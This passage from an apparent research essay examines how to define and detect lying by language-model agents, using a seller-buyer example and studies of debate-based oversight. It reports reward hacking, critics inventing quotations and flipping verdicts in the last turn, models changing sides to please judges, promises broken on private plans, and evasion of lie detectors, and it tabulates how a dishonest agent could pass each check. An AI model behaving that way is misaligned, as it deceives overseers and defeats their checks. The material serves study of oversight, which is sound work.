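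Steps 1 and 2 resemble argument mining, the extraction of arguments from text. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) divides argument mining into four tasks: splitting the text into segments, classifying each segment (as a claim or a premise, for example), finding which segments are related, and deciding whether each relation is an attack or a support. Asking for arguments one at a time avoids most of the first two tasks, but the other two are still necessary, and their results determine the labels.

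*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models could recover the attacks and supports that human annotators had mapped in debates. The models received only the arguments, in order, and a relation counted as correct only if both arguments and the type of relation matched the annotations. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of reported relations that were correct with the share of annotated relations that the models found, and has a maximum of 1.

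| Debates | No worked examples | One worked example | Three worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia, about 13 arguments each | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, 11 to 39 arguments per act | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Sanayei and colleagues also asked the models to rank the arguments by strength and compared their rankings with one computed from the true graph. The best average rank correlation was 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. This second test is less informative for a checker because the computed ranking gives every argument the same initial strength, so a model that marks down an implausible argument loses points for what may be good judgement.

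These were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, which are now old. Larger Llama models did better than smaller ones, so current models will probably recover more of the relations. But the Seller's tester shouldn't assume the extraction is perfect, and should supply worked examples.

### When the labels are wrong

Missing a single attack can make an honest speaker look like a liar. In the bank example, if the extractor finds that B attacks A but misses that C attacks B, then B is accepted, A is rejected, and Bob's honest warning about the bank looks like a lie. On the shortest act of *Twelve Angry Men*, the models in Sanayei and colleagues' test found at most 77% of the relations. An extractor that found each attack independently with that probability, and never invented one, would mislabel A in 0.77 × 0.23, or about 18%, of cases.

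Missing attacks can also make the labels useless without making them obviously wrong. Han and colleagues applied grounded labelling to ten retrieved pieces of evidence per question in three fact-checking datasets. The grounded extension contained all the evidence for 73%, 82% and 94% of the questions in these datasets, so the labels didn't separate good evidence from bad. Some of these collections may have contained no conflict. But if "the batch passes" and "the batch fails" are both labelled as accepted in a tester's framework, an attack is missing.

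The order of the arguments also affects the results. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the *Twelve Angry Men* arguments without changing the relations between them, the rank correlation for Llama 3 70B, given three worked examples, fell from 0.35 to 0.17. A tester should therefore ask about attacks with the arguments in several orders.

The number of rounds of questioning matters just as much. If Bob gives only one argument, he looks like Alex, and if he gives two, he looks like Charles. His label for A goes from accepted to rejected and back to accepted as he gives A, B and C in turn. No particular number of rounds is right, so the tester should continue until the model has no new replies and report whether the label changed during questioning.

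More effort can also give the model arguments that it didn't have when it spoke. Suppose the Seller wrote its message without working through the numbers, and found the decisive objection only after the tester made it reason for ten minutes. The message was careless, and perhaps bullshit by Caminada's definition, but the objection is poor evidence of a lie. The tester should give the model about as much reasoning as it used for the message, and treat any argument it finds only with more reasoning as one it could have had.

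Finally, the labels may not match the answers the model gives when asked directly. Han and colleagues tested ArgLLM, a method in which a model generates arguments for and against a claim and a formula computes the claim's strength from them. On 2,186 binary questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and similar disputes, ArgLLM was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a model that answered directly. The two methods must therefore have disagreed on at least 8.7% of the questions.

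Han and colleagues' own method was more accurate, at 78.4%. It generates arguments from the viewpoints of the people in the debate and starts from a second model's direct estimate of the answer. When they replaced that estimate with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.8%, about the same as for a direct answer, so the arguments added fairly little on their own. A tester should always also ask the model for a direct verdict, and shouldn't accuse it of lying based on a label that contradicts that verdict.

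### "388 of 400 units passed"

Suppose the tester gives the Seller's model the test report and the contract, and the questioning produces four arguments, each of which attacks the one before it:

- P: The batch meets the limit, because 388 of 400 units passed.
- F: It doesn't, because 12 failures in 400 is 3% and the contract allows 2%.
- D: The failure count may be too high, because the testing machine could have been miscalibrated.
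- R: The report includes a calibration certificate from the day of the test.

Nothing attacks R, so R is accepted, D is rejected, F is accepted and P is rejected. In its own framework, the Seller therefore rejects the claim that the batch meets the limit. If the tester had stopped before R, D, F and P would each have had the opposite label, and a Seller that wrote "The batch meets the limit" would have seemed honest.

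That would have been a bad result, because D is only a vague doubt. Grounded labelling accepts any argument that nothing attacks, however far-fetched. Graded frameworks avoid this by giving each argument an initial strength between 0 and 1. Alfano and colleagues estimate these strengths partly from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own output, then adjust them for attacks and supports. With one of the standard formulas that they describe, an argument with initial strength τ and no supporters ends up with the strength

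τ / (1 + α²)

where α is the total final strength of its attackers. Suppose that P starts at 0.5, F at 0.95 and D at 0.1, and the tester has again stopped before R. D stays at 0.1. F falls only slightly, to 0.95 / (1 + 0.1²) = 0.94, and P falls to 0.5 / (1 + 0.94²) = 0.27. The Seller's framework still counts against the claim, even without the certificate.

To set the strengths, the tester still needs the same measurements of belief as before, because the 0.1 for D is in effect the model's credence that the machine was miscalibrated. The framework makes those measurements more useful, but small errors in them matter when an argument is close to the cut-off. In one of Han and colleagues' cases, about a debate on drugs in sport, setting the weights of two attacks to zero moved the final score from 0.526 to 0.492, which reversed the verdict.

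The tester can now compare the Seller's labels with the Buyer's. In the table, each Buyer has received only the sentence "388 of 400 units passed". One Buyer considers 388 out of 400 good enough, while the other checks the figure against the contract.

| Argument | Seller | Buyer that doesn't check | Buyer that checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: the batch meets the limit | rejected | accepted | rejected |
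| F: 3% is over the limit | accepted | doesn't have it | accepted |
| D: the machine may have been miscalibrated | rejected | doesn't have it | doesn't have it |
| R: calibration certificate | accepted | doesn't have it | doesn't have it |

The first Buyer accepts a conclusion that the Seller rejects, because of a true sentence the Seller said. This is deception in Caminada's sense if the Seller chose the sentence for that purpose. The labels don't show why the Seller chose it, so the tester still has to check whether the Seller's choice of facts changes with what the Buyer already knows.

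The second Buyer isn't misled, because it builds F from the Seller's own figure. F is in neither the Seller's message nor the Buyer's existing arguments, so a simple union of the two would leave it out. Takahashi and Yokohama's rule for updating a framework allows a new argument to produce others, and a tester needs something similar. The easiest way is to show the message to a copy of the Buyer and ask what it concludes and why.

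No message can include every argument its author has, so the tester also needs to tell which omissions matter, and comparing labels helps with this. Leaving out R doesn't change whether the first Buyer accepts P, but adding F would make it reject P. The Seller can therefore correct the message by adding the sentence "12 failed, which is over the 2% limit."

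## Judging language-model debaters who argue against their beliefs

A half-truth stops misleading a hearer once someone supplies the missing argument, and debate gives a second agent a reason to supply it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, a person or a weaker model, picks an answer. One model would argue that the Seller's batch meets the limit, another would argue that it fails, and a small model working for the Buyer would decide between them.

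Debate rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model that learns to win debates should learn to argue for the truth. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can only question it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) provided early support, using debaters who could read a text hidden from the judge. Debate helped judges more than consultancy did, and the right answer was easier for debaters to defend than the wrong one.

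### Defending a wrong answer and lying

In most debate experiments, the "dishonest" debater is the one that has to defend the answer marked as wrong, but it isn't lying if it believes that answer. A debater that misread the contract could sincerely defend "The batch meets the limit", probably as well as its opponent defends the truth. A debater on the correct side can also be lying, like Sartre's prisoner, if it believes the other answer. Experimenters who record only which side was right can therefore measure the advantage of truth over falsehood, but to measure the advantage of sincerity over lying, they also need to know what each debater believes.

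Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured the models' beliefs before the debates. They collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with some on contested topics such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and each model's most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers then paraphrased the questions and dropped every one that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

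Carro and colleagues prompted the models to take a clear stance and not stay neutral, so they would record a belief even for a model that had no view. Some of the debaters counted as arguing against their beliefs may therefore have had no belief on the question, which in BIC logic would make them bullshitters rather than liars. Carro and colleagues call their own measurement relatively weak.

### More persuasive, but with worse arguments

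Each pair of models debated all 145 questions before the same judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In sequential debates, the second speaker saw the first speaker's current turn before writing its own, while in simultaneous debates neither debater saw the other's. Every model argued on both sides.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The experimenters measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In simultaneous debates, overall ratings ranged from +111 for o3 to −88 for Gemini. In sequential debates, the rating gap between arguing for and against a belief was fairly small for o3 and Gemini but large for GPT-4o, which was clearly better than Gemini when both argued for what they believed but slightly worse overall. Models also won more consultancies when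 they believed their side, whether or not they had chosen it.

In another test, the models chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with their own. For example, a model that had put duty before retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models changed sides far more often than when the prompt didn't describe the judge (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). Claude and Gemini changed sides more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate. The prompt had told the models that the goal was to win, so this is weak evidence of a general tendency to flatter, but it shows that a tester can't infer a debater's belief from the side it picks.

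GPT-5 compared arguments that a single debater model had written for opposite sides of the same question. It tended to rate the argument against the debater's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported (p < 0.0001 on each). The difference in aggressiveness was small, with GPT-5 choosing the argument against the debater's belief as the less aggressive one 46.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison extends to AI.

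A simpler explanation is that Haiku already favoured one side. In the simultaneous debates, it chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Many of the questions were about things like taking a bribe, on which the debaters and Haiku probably agreed. Debaters would then usually believe the side Haiku preferred, and could win with the weaker argument. The experimenters could rule this out by using only questions on which two debaters disagree, so that the same side is argued by a model that believes it and by one that doesn't. The study is decent evidence that models win more often when defending their own views, but it does little to show that a judge can detect insincerity.

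Speaking order mattered too. In sequential debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. A liar who spoke second would also have this advantage.

### Whether judges correct their errors

A year later, much of the same team tested the judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each. Across the experiments, 507 people and eight language models served as judges, choosing a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

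Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50% (51.3% before and 48.8% after). After debate, more than two in five individual judges still chose the false statement, despite reading a full case against it. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the system prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false view of the topic, it chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it.

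Letting identical judges discuss the case could favour the wrong answer. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A Buyer that wants several judges should probably not use seven copies of one model.

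The study didn't measure what Opus believed, although Opus probably knew many of the facts. The researchers required each debater to stick to a line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up defending the same position. The results show how well a capable model can defend a falsehood when told to, which is probably close to how well it can lie.

### What debaters learn when only winning pays

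A model that defends a falsehood because a prompt told it to may not do its best. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using the votes of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without an opponent, the solver learned reward hacking, which means increasing the reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

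The researchers then added a critic whose reward rose as the solver's votes fell. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found a similar result without training, using ten coding questions. Selecting the attempts that best convinced a lone judge made the answers less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect.

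Training didn't make the critic honest. One version of its prompt labelled it an "Honest Broker" and included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often followed this instruction early in training but rarely later, because conceding reduced its reward. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length.

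Whether the critic was lying depends on what it believed. In a separate experiment, the same model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for doing so. This is evidence that the model could have known which solutions were correct, but not that the critic believed a particular solution was correct when attacking it. The invented quotations are a clearer case. The real text was in the critic's context, which is enough to make them knowing falsehoods by the standard that Hollinsworth and colleagues use.

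*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a bolder tactic. The critic learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions, even though the solutions kept improving. Debate training can thus produce better answers and a more dishonest critic at the same time. A Buyer that only wants the answer may accept this, but it shouldn't trust the critic in any other role.

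### When checking the facts makes things worse

A judge should check what debaters say. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate outperformed consultancy in three of five pairings of models. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tried to verify the critic's view instead of summarising it.

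But a few checks can be worse than none, as *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* found in a 2026 experiment with debates about three fictional worlds. The debaters had a full description of the world, while the judge could only ask another model, a limited number of times, whether the description supported particular statements. The table shows how often the debater defending the wrong answer won.

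| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | no result |

The larger judge's new errors came mostly from faulty checks that marked an honest debater's true statement as false. The smaller judge's usual mistake was to confirm a true but irrelevant statement, then trust the conclusion of the debater who had made it. The Seller's statement that "388 of 400 units passed" could mislead a judge in the same way. A judge that uses its one check on the figure will find it correct, and may then believe the Seller about the limit too.

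### A liar with an announced role

Suppose a debater, Pro, has to argue that the batch meets the limit. Pro has read the report and believes the batch fails. It tells the judge *m*, "The batch meets the limit", believes ¬*m*, and wants the judge to believe *m* so that it wins. Pro therefore meets all three conditions in Sakama and colleagues' definition of lying. Its statement would still count as a lie if the judge were told that a coin toss had assigned Pro its side, because the definition has no condition on what the hearer knows about the speaker's role.

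Pro is an unusual liar, though, because it doesn't need the judge to think it is sincere. It can satisfy LIE_ab(*m*) by intending the judge to believe *m*, without also intending the judge to believe that Pro believes *m* (I_a B_b B_a *m*), which is the intention that defines a lie about truthfulness. The crime boss who talks to a known informant has only the second intention, and an ordinary Seller that writes the same sentence to a Buyer normally has both. A checker that records the two intentions separately can therefore tell an open advocate from a Seller pretending to be honest.

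This assumes that Pro has intentions about the judge's beliefs. A critic trained on votes may have learned only which phrases win them. To try to distinguish the two cases, the tester can fix the verdict in advance, as with the sale, and see whether the false statements disappear.

Calling every assigned debater a liar is not very useful. We could avoid this by requiring that a lie be a genuine assertion, as many philosophers already do. The checker would then have to decide which of Pro's sentences are genuine assertions, and it could use commitments to do so.

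### What an announced role cancels

A judge that has accepted the rules of the debate has in effect agreed in advance not to hold Pro to the truth of "The batch meets the limit" or to believing it, which are two of Singh's three commitments. Pro is still committed to having grounds for the claim, because its job is to supply arguments.

A debater's assigned role doesn't excuse false statements about the evidence. The judge needs statements like "The report gives 388 passes" and "My opponent admits that the machine was faulty" to reach a decision, and a debate is useless if speakers may invent them. These statements should enter the ledger as ordinary claims. An invented quotation is then a violation whichever side the critic was on, and a program can find it by searching the transcript. "I have studied the report and I personally have no doubt" should also be an ordinary claim, because Pro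 can argue its side without saying anything about its own beliefs.

Debate prompts don't always require debaters to cite evidence truthfully. In their 2025 debates, Carro and colleagues told debaters to use logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric and forbade them to concede, but gave no rule about truthful citation, which a specification should include.

The details of the role also matter. An "Honest Broker" has promised a sincere verdict, so its role doesn't excuse an insincere one. The critic that first called a solution correct was speaking against its assigned side, so its role doesn't excuse that statement either. The ledger will therefore contain two claims that can't both be true. The hearer must also know which agent has which role. In the game *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), a player questions two agents, knowing that exactly one is allowed to deceive but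 not which one. The player has agreed to the game, but can't yet discount either agent's statements.

A release also binds only the creditor who gave it. If the Seller's operator pastes Pro's speech into an email to the Buyer, "The batch meets the limit" is an ordinary claim again, because the Buyer has not released anyone.

### What a judge can find in the transcript

Caminada's classes of dishonesty depend on all the arguments a speaker has, but the judge sees only those that the debaters chose to use.

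| Class | What the transcript can show | What requires the debater's other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | An invented quotation, or two claims that conflict | Whether the debater's own arguments defeat its claim |
| Bullshit | Objections that the debater never answers | Whether it had an answer and left it out |
| Deception by true statements | A missing fact, if the opponent supplies it | Whether the debater had that fact when it spoke |

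A judge has grounds to suspect deception when the transcript contains an invented quotation, an unanswered objection or two conflicting claims, but only the invented quotation comes close to proof. A debater may leave an objection unanswered because it ran out of words, and it may contradict itself because it honestly changed its mind.

Suppose Pro's opponent, Con, points out the 12 failures, and Pro replies that the testing machine may have been miscalibrated. A judge that labels these arguments without the calibration certificate will accept Pro's doubt and conclude that the batch passes. Con can supply the certificate if it has the full report, but if only Pro has the report, the debate offers little more protection than a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in consultancies with people to the consultant obscuring the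 relevant evidence.

A debater can manipulate the judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater who makes accurate claims can still choose which truths to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a series of probabilities and biases each one too slightly to affect who wins. The information these biases give the judge about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, Con could win the debate about the batch honestly while picking the facts that most damage one of the Seller's suppliers. A judge who is deciding only whether the batch passes has no reason to look for this.

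A tester who can run the debaters can easily find their other arguments. Experimenters often make each model argue both sides anyway, to cancel out any advantage of one side. If the model cites the certificate as Con but blames the machine as Pro, it can evidently refute its own argument from the same documents. But it may have found the certificate only because playing Con made it look, so the tester should also copy Pro at the end of its speech and ask the copy, with nothing at stake, whether anything in the report rebuts the point about the machine.

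## Choosing a definition for a given system

A plain, exposed lie is dishonest under any definition. If the Seller believes that the batch fails, tells only the Buyer that it passes, and has no answer when challenged, it has lied, shown a deceptive pattern and violated a commitment. The definitions disagree on other cases, so anyone choosing one should look at those cases first.

### Eight cases that divide the definitions

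In the table, the mentalistic verdict depends on whether the agent lied, as BIC logic defines lying. The behavioural verdict depends on whether the agent's statements about the same facts change with the audience or with what it stands to gain. The commitment-based verdict depends on whether the ledger shows a violation. The verdicts assume that the checker has all the evidence each definition requires.

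| Case | Mentalistic | Behavioural | Commitment-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Seller misreads the contract and says the batch passes | Honest | Honest, since it tells everyone the same | Violation |
| The Seller says the batch passes, believing that it fails, but the test was faulty and it does pass | Lie | Dishonest, since it tells its own quality department otherwise | No violation, unless the Buyer asks for grounds and gets none |
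| The Seller lies and nobody ever challenges it | Lie | Dishonest | No violation on record |
| The Seller breaks its promise without any sign of noticing | Lie only if it never meant to keep the promise | Dishonest if it breaks promises mainly when that pays | Violation |
| The Seller promises a report it has no means of sending | Lie only if it knew | Unreliable, but not dishonest if it promises everyone the same | Unjustified at once, violation at the deadline |
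| The Seller says only "388 of 400 units passed" | Half-truth if it meant to mislead, but not a lie | Dishonest if it names the failures to other audiences | No violation until someone asks directly |
| Training has made the Seller believe that the limit is 4% | Honest | Honest | Violation |
| The Buyer believes the Seller's lie and repeats it to a customer | Only the Seller lied | Only the Seller is dishonest | Both are in violation |

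The misread contract and the trained-in belief get the same three verdicts, which is awkward for the mentalistic definition. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. An operator could therefore train a Seller to believe that bad batches are good, so that its claims about them are sincere. This wouldn't always work, since Smith and colleagues report that such training implants some beliefs but not others, and that implausible ones are less likely to take hold. When it works, the operator is the dishonest party. Testing the model's beliefs won't reveal that, but the ledger at least records a violation.

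The ledger misses both the lucky lie and the unchallenged lie. A belief test can find them, and so can comparing what the Seller tells different audiences.

Broken promises are harder to judge. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* found that most models broke assigned promises without mentioning them. In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models write a private plan, announce an action in their own words and then act. In the games where models broke their word most, over 90% of the broken promises were already planned in private. An agent's failure to mention a promise when breaking it is therefore weak evidence of innocence, and a checker should look for the notes the agent wrote when it made the promise. A broken promise can also be harmless. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced expensive meals and then nearly always ordered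 cheap ones, which left the whole group better off, but a ledger would still record a violation almost every time.

Unlike a promise that an agent could have kept but broke, an empty promise is defective when the agent makes it. Tang and colleagues could detect this defect from the agent's set-up, so the ledger can flag it on Monday if the operator discloses which tools the Seller has.

Definitions differ most on half-truths. The judging rule in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* does not count true statements, omissions or steering the customer as false claims. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, does count concealment if the agent knew the missing fact and leaving it out gives the user a false understanding. This broader rule fits the Seller better, but it needs an exception for legitimate secrets. In *Trilemma* (2026),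 which tests how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, one agent kept a personal reason private by giving other true reasons, which its notes described as "selecting true facts". A Seller that hides a failure rate does the same thing, but the Buyer is entitled to know that rate.

### When one agent passes on another's lie

If the Buyer believes "The batch meets the limit" and writes the same sentence to a customer's agent, it is being sincere. If it had no view and repeated the sentence anyway, it would be bullshitting, and if it had noticed the 12 failures, it would be lying too.

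This gives a dishonest operator an easy way around belief tests. One of its agents reads the test report and falsely tells a second agent that the batch passes, and the second agent sells the batch in good faith. A tester who questions only the sales agent will find nothing wrong. Shkolnikov makes the related point that when a person reads out a misleading script, the listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. This is another reason to name the operator as debtor, whichever of its agents wrote the message.

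The Buyer's responsibility also depends on its wording. "The Seller says that the batch meets the limit" commits the Buyer only to having reported the Seller correctly, whereas "The batch meets the limit" makes the Buyer answerable for whether the batch meets it. If the customer challenges the second statement, the Buyer can name the Seller as its source, but a specification should accept this answer only if the Buyer passed on the Seller's exact sentence.

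Agents often change a sentence when they pass it on. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies claims that pass through five agents in sequence, and describes how rephrasing and additions make it hard to tell which agent introduced a claim. A false claim can arise even when the original messages were all true. According to *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that receive true fragments may infer connections between them, treat those connections as established, and pass them on.

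The Buyer might read the Seller's second sentence, "388 of 400 units passed", infer that the batch is fine, and tell the customer, "The Seller's tests show that the batch meets the limit." Neither agent has said anything it believes is false, but the Buyer has made a false claim based on the Seller's half-truth. If the ledger entry includes the source sentence, the customer can see that the Seller never mentioned the limit. This matters because, in Liu's experiment, a model accepted wrong claims from another source far more often when it couldn't check them.

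### Passing the check without being honest

Each definition requires different evidence, and developers who reward an agent for passing a check may get an agent that passes without being honest.

| Evidence | Who can supply it | How a dishonest agent could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated neutral questions, for belief | Anyone who can run a copy of the agent with its context | Give the tester the same false answer, or no stable answer |
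| Activations, for belief | Whoever has the weights | Lie in a way that the probe doesn't pick up |
| Reruns with other audiences and incentives, for behaviour | The developer or operator | Recognise the test, or mislead every audience alike |
| Logs of tool calls, for behaviour | The operator | Mislead about matters that the log doesn't cover |
| Messages under an agreed protocol, for commitments | Either party or the marketplace | Hedge, make claims that nobody can settle, or leave and return under another name |

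Training against a lie detector is risky for this reason. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that such training can make a model either honest or able to evade the detector, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches. The operator can also defeat a belief test without any training by keeping the test report out of the Seller's context, because a Seller that has never seen the 12 failures has no reason to disbelieve its own sales pitch.

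A behavioural test that compares what an agent tells different audiences rewards consistency, so a Seller can pass by also telling its own quality department that the batch is fine. This may cost its operator money, which is some deterrent, but training that rewards consistent answers won't account for that cost.

Changing names is the simplest way to cheat a reputation ledger. Liu proposes attaching reputation to a lasting party and making it non-transferable, so anyone who starts again under a new name loses the trust they built up. A marketplace could also require a deposit from newcomers.

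Still, gaming a ledger is often less harmful than gaming a belief test. A Seller that keeps every promise only to protect its record still delivers what the Buyer paid for, whereas one that has learned to fool a probe may deliver nothing. The ledger loses this advantage for claims that nobody can settle, such as the ten-year lifetime, unless the Buyer asks the Seller for its grounds.

### A procedure for choosing

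1. Can the checker rerun the agent with the same context? If not, use the commitment-based definition, because the checker has no evidence for the others.
2. If the checker can rerun it, does the checker need to predict what the agent will do in situations that nobody can test? If so, use the mentalistic definition, since a belief or goal found in one situation may explain behaviour in another.
3. If the checker only needs to find misleading messages and correct them, use the behavioural definition.
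4. Will anyone outside rely on what the agent says? If so, add a ledger, whatever the earlier answers were.

A developer testing its own model will usually choose the mentalistic definition, because it wants to know whether the model would deceive people after release, and it has the weights and can run as many copies as it likes. Cooney and colleagues give the best argument for caring about belief. A single harmful action could be a mistake that won't recur, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal is a reason to expect more harm. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a mentalistic definition adapted from psychology, under which a model deceives if it deliberately conceals or fabricates facts to create or maintain a belief that it considers false.

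Nobody can yet apply such a definition with much confidence. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other auditing tools. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the old attempts to teach apes language, advises caution with words like "deception" unless an experiment shows that the model privately represents the truth while misleading someone. Developers should follow this advice and report a knowing falsehood only when the model's answers to neutral questions, asked in several forms as Smolin and Wilder did, agree with some independent evidence. Otherwise they should just describe what the model did.

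An operator running a closed team of agents, such as agents that test units, write reports and sell, has less need for a theory of their minds. It owns the prompts, tools and logs, and it wants to stop false messages before they reach outsiders. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) argues for leaving intention out of the definition because researchers don't yet know whether the concept is useful for language models. Researchers who study animals have the same problem and use a similar definition. *AgentDecept* shows how to apply such a definition to logs. Its judges compare user-facing statements with the execution record and look for ones that materially mislead. They excuse honest uncertainty, failed tasks and reliance on a corrupted tool result that the agent had no reason to suspect. If the agents share a database, the operator can also rerun the query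 behind a message, as Ben Khaled and Monticolo propose.

Shkolnikov objects to behavioural definitions with the example of a system that flips two coins, one to decide whether to trade on inside information and the other to decide whether to admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs it trades and doesn't admit it, so a checker who judges single runs will call it deceitful, even though it doesn't choose its reports for their effect on anyone. This is a good argument against judging one run at a time, but a weaker one against looking for patterns, because over many runs the system's reports don't depend on whether there was a trade to hide. The operator should block the false message whether it results from deception or chance, but needs to rerun the system before choosing a remedy, because training against deception is the wrong way to fix random behaviour.

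### Strangers' agents in an open market

When agents from different companies meet in a market, commitments are the only practical basis for a definition. Part of the case for them comes from older research on multi-agent systems. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) asks whether the field is repeating earlier work, and points out that researchers already had clear definitions of agents and multi-agent systems, as well as communication standards meant to connect agents from different developers. *Contemporary Agent Technology* replies that language-model agents are a new kind of agent, more flexible but less predictable, and that the old theory is now most useful for analysing and steering their conversations. It rejects using that theory as a blueprint for a rigid language.

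Both are partly right, because the Buyer can do without FIPA's message types but needs a rule about which sentences bind the Seller. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* continues the tradition of supplying such rules. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) applies promise theory, a separate tradition that builds contracts out of voluntary promises, and requires all parties to understand the language of the promises.

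Models from different companies don't reliably meet that requirement. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. This is the most serious objection to relying on commitments between strangers, because a Seller might break a commitment without having understood that it made one. The marketplace can largely deal with this by setting the rules at registration and contractually binding the operators, who can understand the terms.

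Courts may help to enforce such rules. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) discusses a German and a Canadian decision that may indicate a trend towards holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their websites say. The German case is still on appeal. A California law enacted in 2025 bars defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

The other difficulty is evidence, because when an unfamiliar agent says "the tests passed", the receiver has only that statement to rely on. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes sending each claim with records from a log that the sending agent can't write to. A separate service keeps the log and signs the messages. The receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts the agent's own report as proof. In an experiment with 712 false messages, this protocol accepted ten, while the ordinary A2A protocol,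 which doesn't check such claims, accepted all of them. Each of the ten cited a test that had passed but then failed after someone changed the code.

With this approach, the Buyer has to trust whoever runs the signer instead. If the Seller's operator runs it, the Buyer has gained little, so an independent test laboratory or the marketplace should run it. The protocol also can't prove that the Seller left nothing out, since the Seller chooses which records to send.

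### A layered specification for the Seller and the Buyer

The Seller and the Buyer can combine the definitions, applying the easy check to every message and the more demanding ones to a few. Suppose they trade in a marketplace whose rules require each operator to give an independent auditor access to a copy of its agent.

The ledger covers every message:

1. Each claim or promise gets an entry with the exact sentence, the operator as debtor, and the source if the agent is relaying someone else's claim.
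2. A claim on which payment depends must come with evidence from a record that the Seller can't write. Otherwise the ledger marks it as unproven, and the Buyer doesn't pay on the strength of it.
3. Before paying, the Buyer asks a direct question about every term of the contract, and the Seller must answer yes, no or "I don't know".
4. The Buyer may ask "How do you know?" about anything the Seller asserted, and "What makes you think so?" about anything it hedged or implied.
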